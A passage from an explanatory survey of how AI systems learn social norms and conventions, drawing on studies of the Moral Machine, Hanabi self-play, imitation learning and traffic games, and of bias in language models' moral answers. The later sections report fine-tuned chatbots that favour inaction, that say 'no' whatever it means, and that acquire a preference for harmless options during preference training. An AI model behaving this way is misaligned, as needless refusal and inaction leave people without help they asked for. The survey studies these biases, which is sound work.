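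The Moral Machine team replied that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, since every dilemma varied at least one other thing. If most had done this, the preference for the young would have disappeared. The team also pointed out that only the first two options contained the word "kill". When Bigman and Gray changed the third option to mention killing, support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. But 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender, and 84.7 per cent wanted them to ignore status.

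The team also had unpublished data from visitors who had adjusted a slider for each preference after finishing their dilemmas. The middle of each slider meant equal treatment, and more than 585,000 people moved at least one slider. They still tended to favour the young, but the most common position on social status was equality, although their choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of high status. This change is more striking because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices, which would have tended to keep people close to that position.

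The two teams still disagree about age, but their evidence on social status agrees. A policy fitted to the votes would favour executives over homeless people, and most of the voters would reject that rule if asked directly. The forced choices may have revealed a real bias in how people decide, but the voters did not endorse it as a norm for cars.

### Whose preferences survive averaging

Even if the votes were sincere, averaging them would give minorities less influence than their share of the population. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a simplified population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. Each group's preferences are represented by a set of weights, which can be drawn as an arrow. The average of the weights is a third arrow between those two, closer to the majority's. The share of disagreements between the groups that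 the minority wins is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

This formula gives a minority of 30 per cent about 26 per cent of the disputed cases if the groups' arrows are at right angles, but only about 12.5 per cent if the arrows are 150 degrees apart. The minority loses more influence the more strongly it disagrees with the majority.

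These figures depend on everyone reporting their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can exaggerate its preferences to cancel the minority's influence. Whenever the reporting game has an equilibrium in which neither group randomises, the majority wins every dispute. Following a randomly chosen person's preferences would give each group its proportional share and remove the incentive to lie, but it would leave each decision to one person's opinion.

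*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests another approach on the Moral Machine data. It fits one model to each country, treats the countries as voters, and applies voting rules meant to share influence fairly over a long series of decisions. It cautions that its results don't show that such models are suitable for automating moral reasoning. Proportional rules can protect a minority's norms from the majority, whether those norms are good or bad.

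### When a few changed words reverse the answer

A model can also match people's labels without learning the norm behind them. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested classifiers trained on Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives in which crowdworkers wrote a moral and an immoral action for each situation. The classifiers initially labelled 99.8 per cent of the test cases correctly.

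Fitzgerald then built contrast sets, which are altered copies of test cases used to find out what a model relies on. Some changes reversed the correct label but left nearly all the text the same. For example, "she took the wallet from the table and left" describes a theft in most contexts, but not if "the wallet" becomes "her own wallet". A classifier that has learned to associate taking wallets with wrongdoing will label both sentences as wrong.

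| Change to the test cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Misleading social norm attached | 98.8% |
| Wording that hints at a particular label | 77% |
| Small edits that reverse the correct label | as low as 51% |

The edits in the last row could be as short as three to five words. With two possible labels, 51 per cent is about what random guessing would score. Attaching the wrong norm to a story hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the classifiers made little use of the norm and relied mainly on other features of the text. Fitzgerald concludes that many ethics models have overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of their training data that do not hold elsewhere.

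The 51 per cent is the worst result from a four-week course project on classifiers trained on a single dataset, so it doesn't show how often current language models make such mistakes. The project does show that near-perfect agreement with human labels can depend on patterns in how people write about wrongdoing. In the terms used earlier, such a pattern is a spurious correlation rather than a spurious norm, because nobody enforces it.

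### Predicting a norm and judging it

Large language models have learned more about norms than these classifiers had. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. The study also had 555 participants, all Americans, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked four language models to estimate each scenario's average rating, and compared the models' errors with how far each person's ratings were from the average.

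| Model | Average error (points) | People with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the people were giving their own opinions. Suppose half of a group rates a behaviour 2 and the other half rates it 8. A model that answers 5 makes no error, while every person is off by 3 points, even though each reported their own view accurately. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison, arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard, but they agree that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

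The models also made similar mistakes. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because they didn't account for churchgoers reading hymns and prayers. All four overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the cinema, which may reflect how often films and books show it. Checking several models against each other would therefore miss some errors. Even so, the models' estimates were close to people's ratings across hundreds of combinations of behaviour and setting, so the models had learned a lot about what Americans approve of.

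None of this shows whether the norms are good. The accuracy score depends only on the model's estimates and people's ratings, so if a behaviour turned out to be harmful but people still approved of it, a model that predicted their approval would keep the same score.

The Melbourne raters condemned players for withholding wasteful contributions. A model that predicted their ratings perfectly would get the same score whether the contributions were wasteful or made everyone richer. A model that rated contributing nothing as appropriate, because it had worked out the payoffs, would get a worse score.

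Accurate predictions can still help someone who wants to change a norm. A model that predicts the Melbourne raters would disapprove could advise a player to avoid criticism by contributing, or warn the group that its members expect one another to waste money. Both responses rely on the same prediction, so a test of how well the model predicts ratings cannot show which one it would give.

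## Conventions from self-play and from copying people

A model that predicts people's ratings only has to describe a norm, whereas a policy has to act on one. Policies can copy a group's conventions from recorded behaviour, but they can also develop their own when they train together without people. A policy that relies on conventions developed this way can earn an almost perfect score in training and still be useless to anyone it didn't train with.

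### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a simple game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

In self-play, one algorithm trains both players together. At first they pull levers at random. Suppose they match on the fourth lever. The reward makes both more likely to pull it again, and before long they pull it every time and earn 1. But the fourth lever is no better than the other eight that give a reward of 1, so a second training run may well settle on the seventh. If an agent from one run meets an agent from another, they match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the inferior lever, but self-play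 avoids it because partners who train together earn more from the others.

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, finds the safe lever by changing the training partner. Self-play looks for the policy π that maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected reward when the policy's two players meet. Other-Play instead maximises

average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

where each φ is a symmetry, meaning a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine levers that pay 1. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever therefore trains with a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine, and it earns 0.11. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent to swap places with, so an agent that always pulls it always meets a partner that does the same. Hedging doesn't help: an agent that divides its pulls equally between the 0.9 lever and the fourth averages only about 0.25.

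The 0.9 lever would be an inefficient convention for two players who could agree in advance, since both would gain by agreeing on any of the others. Strangers can't make that agreement, so whether a convention is inefficient depends on which alternatives the players can coordinate on. A score earned with a familiar partner doesn't measure this.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

The same thing happens in more complicated games such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint token to point out every card of one colour or number in their partner's hand. Three failed plays end the game.

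Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods: the leading self-play method of the time, that method plus Other-Play, that method plus an extra task of predicting which cards were playable, and that method plus both. They then compared how each agent scored when playing with its training partner (self-play) and with agents from other runs of the same method (cross-play).

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
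|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would miss the difference. The standard agents had developed private codes. One used a hint about a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

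Other-Play discourages such codes by shuffling the colours separately for each player during training, so that no particular colour can carry a secret meaning. It cannot remove codes that treat all colours alike, such as the one used by the least compatible Other-Play agent, in which a hint of any colour meant "play your fifth card". The method also requires someone to identify the game's symmetries beforehand, which is much easier for a card game than for a conversation or street traffic.

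In a small test, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent trained using both additions and one with a standard self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and ran out of lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. Neither agent had trained on human data. The self-play agent's conventions were arbitrary, and they failed because people didn't share them.

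### Watching the group before joining it

Other-Play is designed for agents that have never observed their partners. An agent that is about to join an established group can do better by observing the group first. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) gives the example of self-driving cars that train together in a simulator. The cars may learn to avoid each other perfectly but still drive on the wrong side of the road for the country where they are deployed.

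Their solution is to add a few samples of the group's behaviour to the training objective. Each sample records a situation s and the action a that a group member took in it. The agent still trains by self-play, but now maximises

reward in the game + λ × Σ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the recorded action, and λ determines how much the samples count. The logarithm is 0 if the policy is certain to take the recorded action, and becomes very negative as the probability approaches zero. The samples therefore penalise conventions that conflict with the group's, while the game reward teaches the agent everything that the samples don't cover. Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved, for a simpler learning rule and a certain class of games, that starting from such samples can only increase the chance of learning the group's convention.

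They tested the method in three games. In one, a traffic game, ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 if they hit another agent. Some training runs produced groups that kept to the left, and others produced groups that kept to the right. Twenty samples, two from each agent, were enough to guide a newcomer to the side its group used. An agent that only imitated those 20 samples, without playing the game, drove badly.

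In the second game, a speaker that knew which of three landmarks was the goal sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, which had to find that landmark. There are 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so a speaker and a listener from separately trained pairs hardly ever understood each other. Imitation was enough to train speakers, which only have to learn three symbols. It failed for listeners, which also have to learn how to move, but the combined method worked with relatively few samples.

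In the third game, two agents could collect plants worth 1 each or catch a stag together, which gave 5 to both. None of the pairs trained by ordinary self-play learned to hunt, because an agent that went after the stag alone got nothing. Agents that also received samples from a hunting pair often learned to hunt, and they scored higher than pairs that had trained together without samples.

The stag result shows that observing others can help an agent escape a poor convention. But Lerer and Peysakhovich created the hunters by training them on altered payoffs. Their method assumes that the group has settled on a stable convention, whether good or bad.

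In the A/B game, where everyone playing A is better but the group plays B, the method would lead to B, because one observation is enough to make the worse norm score higher. Suppose two copies of a policy train together with λ set to 1, as in the experiments, and a single recorded move of B. If they always play B, they earn 2 a round and the sample adds no penalty. If they play A 99 per cent of the time, they earn about 2.94, but the sample adds a penalty of about 4.6, because the logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6, and their total is about −1.7.

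All the groups in these experiments were made up of artificial agents. The results show that a newcomer can learn a convention from very little data, but they are not evidence about human conventions in particular.

### Copying every action alike

Without the game reward, the objective above becomes that of imitation learning, which simply maximises

Σ log π(a | s)

over all the recorded actions. The formula has no term for what an action achieved. When an Awá arrow-maker straightens a shaft and then picks a dark feather, the two actions count equally, although only the first helps the arrow to fly straight. A policy that left out the feather would get a lower score, just as if it had left out the straightening. Imitation therefore copies habit and purpose alike.

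A policy also scores better under the formula when it matches the proportions in the records. If seven out of ten arrow-makers smoke their feathers in a given situation, the best-scoring policy smokes them with probability 0.7. An action that rarely appears in the records adds little to the total, however important it is when it occurs. A policy trained on a small collection may therefore learn a common but pointless practice much better than a rare but useful one.

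### Measuring what a hint conveys

Hanabi offers a way to check which conventions survive copying, because researchers can calculate how risky each play would be for someone who took every hint literally. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare that calculation with what happened:

convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate

Suppose a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card fits only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. After the player rules out the cards in view, eight possible cards remain, and three of them fit. Based only on the literal meaning of the hints, the play has a 5 in 8 chance of failing, or 62.5 per cent. If players made many such plays and only 10 per cent failed, the gap between the literal and actual failure rates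 would be 52.5 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap is zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only what the game has revealed, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. So if the first two conditions hold, a gap shows that the partner's choices carried extra information. It doesn't prove that the two players shared a convention, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also produces a gap.

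People's plays depended heavily on this extra information. In games between humans, the card that looked safest on a literal reading of the hints would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time, while the cards people chose failed only 5.3 per cent. When people played with three hand-written agents, they took similar risks with all three, judging by the literal content of the hints, but their failure rates varied from 14.4 to 34.4 per cent. They failed most often with the agent that didn't account for how they would act on its hints. Some of those failures may have come from people reading intentions into the hints that weren't there.

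In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (October 2026), Fukushima and Puphal used the measure to compare people with five artificial agents trained by off-belief learning. In this method, the level 1 agent learns to interpret its partner's past actions as if they had been random, so it takes hints literally. The level 2 agent learns to interpret actions as if the level 1 agent had chosen them, and so on up to level 5. None of the agents learned from human games. The human data consisted of 425 games by 155 players on a public website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions.

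| Players | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Level 1 agent | 1.57 |
| Level 5 agent | 21.68 |
| Humans | 26.16 |

Level 5 averaged 24.16 points per game and the humans 18.52, even though the human gap was larger, so a larger gap doesn't mean better play. The website's games come from players of all abilities. A second collection, which excluded low-scoring games, averaged 23.45 points with a gap of 27.62.

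People and agents shared some conventions. Three-quarters of level 5's gap came from the rule that a colour hint marks a card as safe to play now. Plays that followed this rule had a literal failure probability of 41.1 per cent but failed 0.8 per cent of the time. People had almost the same gap in this situation. They also used a convention that level 5 hardly ever used, which the community calls a finesse, where a hint about one card means the partner should play a different one. When people played an unhinted card immediately after a colour hint about another card, the literal failure probability was 69.6 per cent, but the actual failure rate was 5.7 per cent.

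Fukushima and Puphal also tested how useful the agents' conventions were by preventing level 5 from making certain kinds of play. Blocking any one of its eight most prominent conventions reduced its score by at most 0.39 points out of 25, and blocking the same number of plays at random produced much of the same loss. Blocking all eight at once reduced the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the separate losses. The agents could apparently replace one convention with another as long as some remained.

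One of the eight accounted for little of the gap and had no detectable value. The agents did slightly better without it in the first test, but a repeat did not confirm that gain. Evidently, reinforcement learning can teach a policy a convention that makes no measurable difference to its score. Such a convention is not a silly rule in the sense used here, because the agents don't punish each other for ignoring it.

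### What copies of human players lose

In an appendix, Fukushima and Puphal report training a clone of human players by imitation on 1,700 games from the second collection. For comparison, they trained another clone the same way on level 5's games. Neither clone could play coherently with a copy of itself, and every game between two copies of the human clone scored zero. The researchers therefore measured each clone's conventions while it played with level 5.

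| Situation | Gap for humans | Gap for the human clone |
|---|---|---|
| Colour hint about another card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Number hint about another card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | +48.8 | −32.0 |

The clone had learned the common convention. When a colour hint had just pointed to its newest card, its gap was 59.9 points, compared with 56.8 for level 5. The human advantage disappeared in the rarer situations in the table. The clone had learned that people sometimes play their newest card without any hint about it, but not when they do so. Its own plays of this kind failed 95.5 per cent of the time, much worse than the literal prediction.

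The losses tracked how rare the situations were in the training games rather than how much people gained from them. Plays of cards that no hint had touched made up less than 2 per cent of the data. More data helped the clones of level 5, whose pattern of gaps correlated with the original's at 0.84 after 1,858 games and 0.97 after 20,000, and it might help the human clone in the same way. Some of the human clone's failures may also be due to its partner, level 5, which rarely uses a hint about one card to mean another. A person who interpreted level 5's hints as finesses would fail too. The clone of level 5 did better in this situation with the same partner, but it had learned that partner's own conventions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the partner contributed to the human clone's failures.

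Even so, the experiment suggests that an AI system could acquire bad norms even if the people it copies have none. The finesse is useful among people who know it, but it becomes a harmful habit when a policy copies the risky play without the understanding that makes it safe. Measuring overall similarity to human play would hardly reveal this, because the affected situations are so rare.

### Inferring what people value from a cooking game

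In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could learn the altruism of particular cultural groups. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play a version of the video game Overcooked.

Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. A second cook had to walk much further for its onions and called for help. The players didn't know that this cook was a computer program. They could pass it an onion, but this left less time for their own soups. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

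For each group, the algorithm started with an arbitrary reward function, a rule that assigned a value to features of the game such as an onion in the player's own pot. It trained a policy to maximise that reward and compared how often the policy and the people reached each state of the game. It then adjusted the reward function to reduce the gap, and repeated these steps. The agent trained on Latino players valued sharing more highly, relative to cooking, than the agent trained on White players. This difference persisted in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

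The researchers then gave the agents a different task, in which they could keep money or donate it to a poorer agent. They set the value of an agent's own money to 1. For the value of the other agent's money, they reused the number from the kitchen task, which was 0.27 for the "Latino" agent and 0.08 for the "White" one. The "Latino" agent donated more often. The researchers decided by hand that money should count as onions had, so the agents didn't make this transfer on their own. They also didn't test people on the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups of people would differ in the same way.

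The agents learned something from human behaviour, but it may not have been a cultural norm. Differences within each group were larger than the difference between the groups' averages. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino participants, and Oliveira and colleagues say that gender may also influence sharing. They didn't ask what participants thought others expected of them, and players couldn't punish anyone for refusing to share. In Bicchieri's terms, the experiment shows a pattern of behaviour but not the expectations that would make it a norm.

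An inferred reward transfers to new situations more easily than a copied action. An agent that only imitated the players would have no basis for deciding what to do with money. Bad values would transfer too, and *Culturally-attuned AI* warns that such a system could learn stereotypes and discrimination if these are common in the group it observes. The paper suggests filtering what the system learns from and what it does, which requires someone to decide in advance what to exclude. Inverse reinforcement learning may also fail to find people's real purposes, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

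### Writing the norms down

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (July 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues took another approach. They worked out the norms from human behaviour and then stated them explicitly. They recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people in a simple traffic game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both wanted to cross an intersection first. Each started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. The first to cross gained another 50. If they collided, both lost their points and received a penalty, which was 100 for the vehicle's player and 150 for the pedestrian's.

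By comparing successful encounters with unsuccessful ones, Yang and colleagues identified three principles:

- Outcome predictability means that it becomes clear early on who will go first. The researchers measured this by the entropy of the predicted outcome, which is zero when one result is certain and highest when a collision and either player crossing first are equally likely.
- Value alignment means that one player claims priority while the other gives way. The researchers estimated how far each player's movements favoured the other, as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In good encounters the two angles added up to about 90°. A lower total meant that both were pushing ahead, and a higher one that both were holding back.
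- Advantage awareness means that the player in the stronger position goes first, for example because they are closer to the intersection.

They then put these principles into the instructions for five language models. Given only a description of the task, three of the models created a higher estimated risk of collision than humans did, but were no more likely to cross first. Adding the principles improved coordination in all five. Language models respond too slowly to play in real time, so the researchers trained a small, fast policy to copy the decisions of one of the five, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When this policy played with a person, the pair's total score was nearly four times that of a person and a policy without the principles, and 43 per cent higher than that of two humans.

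The agents trained to imitate the human encounters all did worse than the policy with explicit principles, and the one trained only on the best encounters did worse than those trained on a wider range. Yang and colleagues suggest that its training data had no examples of recovering from a bad start. If so, developers who filter out bad human behaviour before training may also remove the examples that a policy needs when something goes wrong.

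Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination, but their evidence is narrower. The imitation agents were small, trained on a few thousand encounters lasting about six seconds each, and competed against other programs rather than people. The Hanabi clones of level 5 improved considerably with more data, and larger traffic data sets might help too.

Making the norms explicit allows people to object to them, including the third principle. Even when the starting positions were equal, the vehicle was more likely to go first, which the researchers attribute to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision. A policy that follows this pattern will coordinate smoothly with people, but it also adopts a norm under which the more vulnerable party gives way. The scores show that the norm prevents collisions, but not that it is fair or that a norm giving pedestrians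 priority would work less well if everyone followed it.

### Rolling stops

Tesla introduced a "rolling stop" function in a software update in October 2020, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) it submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The function let cars roll slowly through stop signs, as many human drivers do. Because Tesla added this behavior as a function, the cars don't seem to have inherited it from human drivers. Tesla decided to disable the function in January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator.

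The full text, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes the function as a set of rules. The car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour only if the driver had enabled the function, no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists were nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. Otherwise it came to a complete stop. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. A habit that a network learned from recordings would not normally come with a setting and a list of conditions. Tesla's engineers may have had human drivers in mind when they wrote the rules, but the filing doesn't give their reasons.

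Tesla's newer software does learn from people. Tesla's *Article 39*, a statement on why the system does not fit an existing driver-assistance regulation, describes a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Developers who select good driving can still pass on a bad habit if careful drivers share it or the people choosing the examples don't regard it as a fault.

NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's system since October 2025 over possible traffic violations, including crashes in which cars entered an intersection against a red light. Four of those crashes caused injuries. Some of the cars had apparently come to a complete stop before driving on, and several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. The failures there may have more to do with how the system perceived the signals than with a habit learned from drivers. NHTSA defines the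 alleged defect, in its request for information from Tesla, by how the car responds to signals, signs and lane markings. This covers both learned and programmed behaviour, so confirming the defect would not show that the cars had copied people.

Instructions to the people who prepare training data can also introduce a norm. Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla employees who labelled driving videos. According to InsideEVs' summary of the report, *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*, the company told some of them to ignore signs banning U-turns or right turns on red so that the system would drive more like a human. If that account is correct, any resulting violations would be learned from training data, but they would come from Tesla's decision about which rules its cars should learn.

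## Bias in language models' answers to moral dilemmas

People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting, which is known as omission bias. In a study of 313 participants, *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated a classic 1991 demonstration of this bias and found it again. A language model trained on human writing and human ratings could inherit the bias, weaken it or exaggerate it. It could also pick up habits that people don't have, much as the Hanabi clone learned to copy people's risky plays but made them at the wrong moments.

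### One choice, four questions

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of how researchers can detect such bias. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the meeting to help? Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? Both questions describe the same choice, so anyone who answers "yes" to one should answer "no" to the other, and anyone who answers "no" to both is responding to the wording.

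Consistent answers alone don't reveal omission bias, because a person who stays on the call may think the call matters more. To test for the bias, a researcher has to change which option requires action. If the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, helping means staying where you are. The table shows how three imaginary people would answer.

| Where you are | Question | Always helps | Prefers not to act | Prefers the word "no" |
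|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate | Do you leave for the call? | No | No | No |
| With your roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

The two questions about being on the call are enough to separate these three people. But someone who thinks the call matters more would give the same answers as the person who prefers not to act. The other two questions separate that pair, because only the person who values the call more would leave the roommate for it. If a researcher asked only the two questions about leaving, the person who prefers not to act and the person who likes the word "no" would answer identically.

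In practice, a model's answers vary, so researchers compare frequencies. Suppose a model chooses to help 50 per cent of the time when helping requires action and 90 per cent when it doesn't, averaged over both wordings. The 40-percentage-point difference measures its preference for inaction. To measure its preference for "no", researchers compare how often it chooses the same option when choosing it means answering "yes" and when it means answering "no".

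### Comparing models with people

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people's and language models' answers to dilemmas in a series of studies. In the first, they gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were social dilemmas, such as whether to save water during a drought. The researchers asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a person would.

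In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that this was true whether or not the action broke a moral rule.

The models' answers to the social dilemmas also depended on which choice required action. They were more altruistic than people, but almost only when the altruistic choice was to carry on as before. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but when it didn't, as with staying in a hated job that helps many people, they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average. During the pollution alerts in Eugene, a model like this would tell a resident who already cycled to keep cycling, but might well not tell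 a driver to leave the car at home.

The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings while the act stayed the same. The models again favoured inaction. Unlike people, most models also tended to answer "no" whichever option it stood for. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

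The third study, which involved 491 people, adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. These are closer to what people usually ask a chatbot than historical and medical dilemmas are. The models showed both biases again. 404 Media reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. Wording affected people too, but even the least affected model was about twice as sensitive to it.

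### Which stage of training produces the biases

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One was only pretrained, another was fine-tuned for use as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases and that the other two did not.

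The preference for "no" cannot simply be a copy of how people answer dilemmas, because people don't answer that way. People do have an omission bias, but the chatbot's may not have come from theirs. If pretraining on human text had passed the bias on, the pretrained model and Centaur, which had learned from people's choices in experiments, should have shown it too, but neither did.

People still had a part in producing the chatbot, because developers fine-tune chatbots partly on human ratings. Raters may prefer an adviser that doesn't urge drastic action, even if they would sometimes take it themselves. The model would then have learned what people like to hear from a chatbot, which can differ from how they decide. Ratings are also a poor way to catch inconsistency, because it appears only when someone compares answers. If one rater sees a sensible "no" to "Do you leave the meeting?" and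 another sees a sensible "no" to "Do you stay?", neither has a reason to mark the answer down. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that developers should test for inconsistent responses with methods from psychology, because human ratings are not enough to detect such biases.

The comparison covers only one family of models. Lack of bias also does not prove good judgement, because a model that answered at random would show neither bias.

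Newer work suggests that fine-tuning also produces a related tendency, a preference for harmless options. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked this preference through the training of OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish intermediate versions. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the preference stayed flat through pretraining and through imitation of example answers. It jumped during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A reasoning model from the same family went through the same stages without acquiring the preference. The Instruct model's pairs ranked replies in conversations, while the reasoning model's pairs contrasted a strong and a weak model's work on reasoning tasks. This suggests that the preference came from what the pairs rewarded rather than from the training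 method.

Pretraining probably still matters for other values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the scoring models developers train on human rankings partly reflect the pretrained models they were built from. For example, the choice of pretrained model affected how much weight the scores gave to agency (roughly, pursuing one's own goals) and communion (roughly, bonds with others). More ranking data narrowed these differences. Two developers who used the same rankings but different pretrained models could therefore end up with chatbots that had somewhat different values.

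### When "Case 1" becomes "(A)"

A model's answer does not always depend on the dilemma, though all of these comparisons assume that it does. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave four models crash dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine survey. Like people, the models mostly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preferences tended to be more uncompromising than people's, so models seem to exaggerate this human habit too.

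In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment on one of those models, a small version of Llama 2, using 50,000 scenarios. With the original labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2", they got nearly the same results as Takemoto. They then relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios. With the new labels, the model nearly always either chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its preferences on the nine traits almost entirely reversed.

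If the scenarios are unbalanced, a model's preference for a label such as "Case 1" can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's scenarios were unbalanced. If "Case 1" spares the older group in 60 per cent of the scenarios, for example, a model that always chooses "Case 1" will appear to favour the old even though it ignores age. When Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several traits, but small changes to the prompt could still shift the preferences of every model they tested. The models were much more reliable when one option was clearly better.

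Studies of how models choose between social groups need the same precautions. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on four dilemmas involving protected attributes (characteristics covered by discrimination law, such as race or sex). They found significant biases in every model, though the preferred groups varied with the model and the dilemma. Open-source models had stronger preferences for marginalised groups. Models would not obviously acquire that preference by copying the Moral Machine's voters, who slightly favoured people of high status.

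### What a "no" is made of

Later experiments deal with the labelling problem by systematically varying the form of the question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with different amounts of reasoning, in 1.35 million trials. Huang points out that a "no" combines the word itself, its place in the list of options and the verdict it expresses, and that a model could be biased toward any of these.

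To separate the word from its place, Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, and printed the options as "yes or no" in some prompts and "no or yes" in others. For each order, Huang calculated

bias = P(chooses the course when "yes" expresses it) − P(chooses it when "no" expresses it)

A model that ignores the wording scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, meaning it was 91 percentage points less likely to choose a course of action if choosing it meant saying "yes". When "no" came first, it scored about −0.49. The average of these scores, −0.70, measures the bias toward "no". Half their difference, 0.21, measures the bias toward whichever option came last.

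To isolate the verdict, Huang had the models answer with neutral letters, sometimes using "A" for yes and sometimes for no. With words and positions balanced this way, Sonnet 4.5 had no detectable preference for approving or disapproving. Its apparent negativity was a bias toward a particular word and answer position, which makes it even less like a moral attitude that a model could have learned from people.

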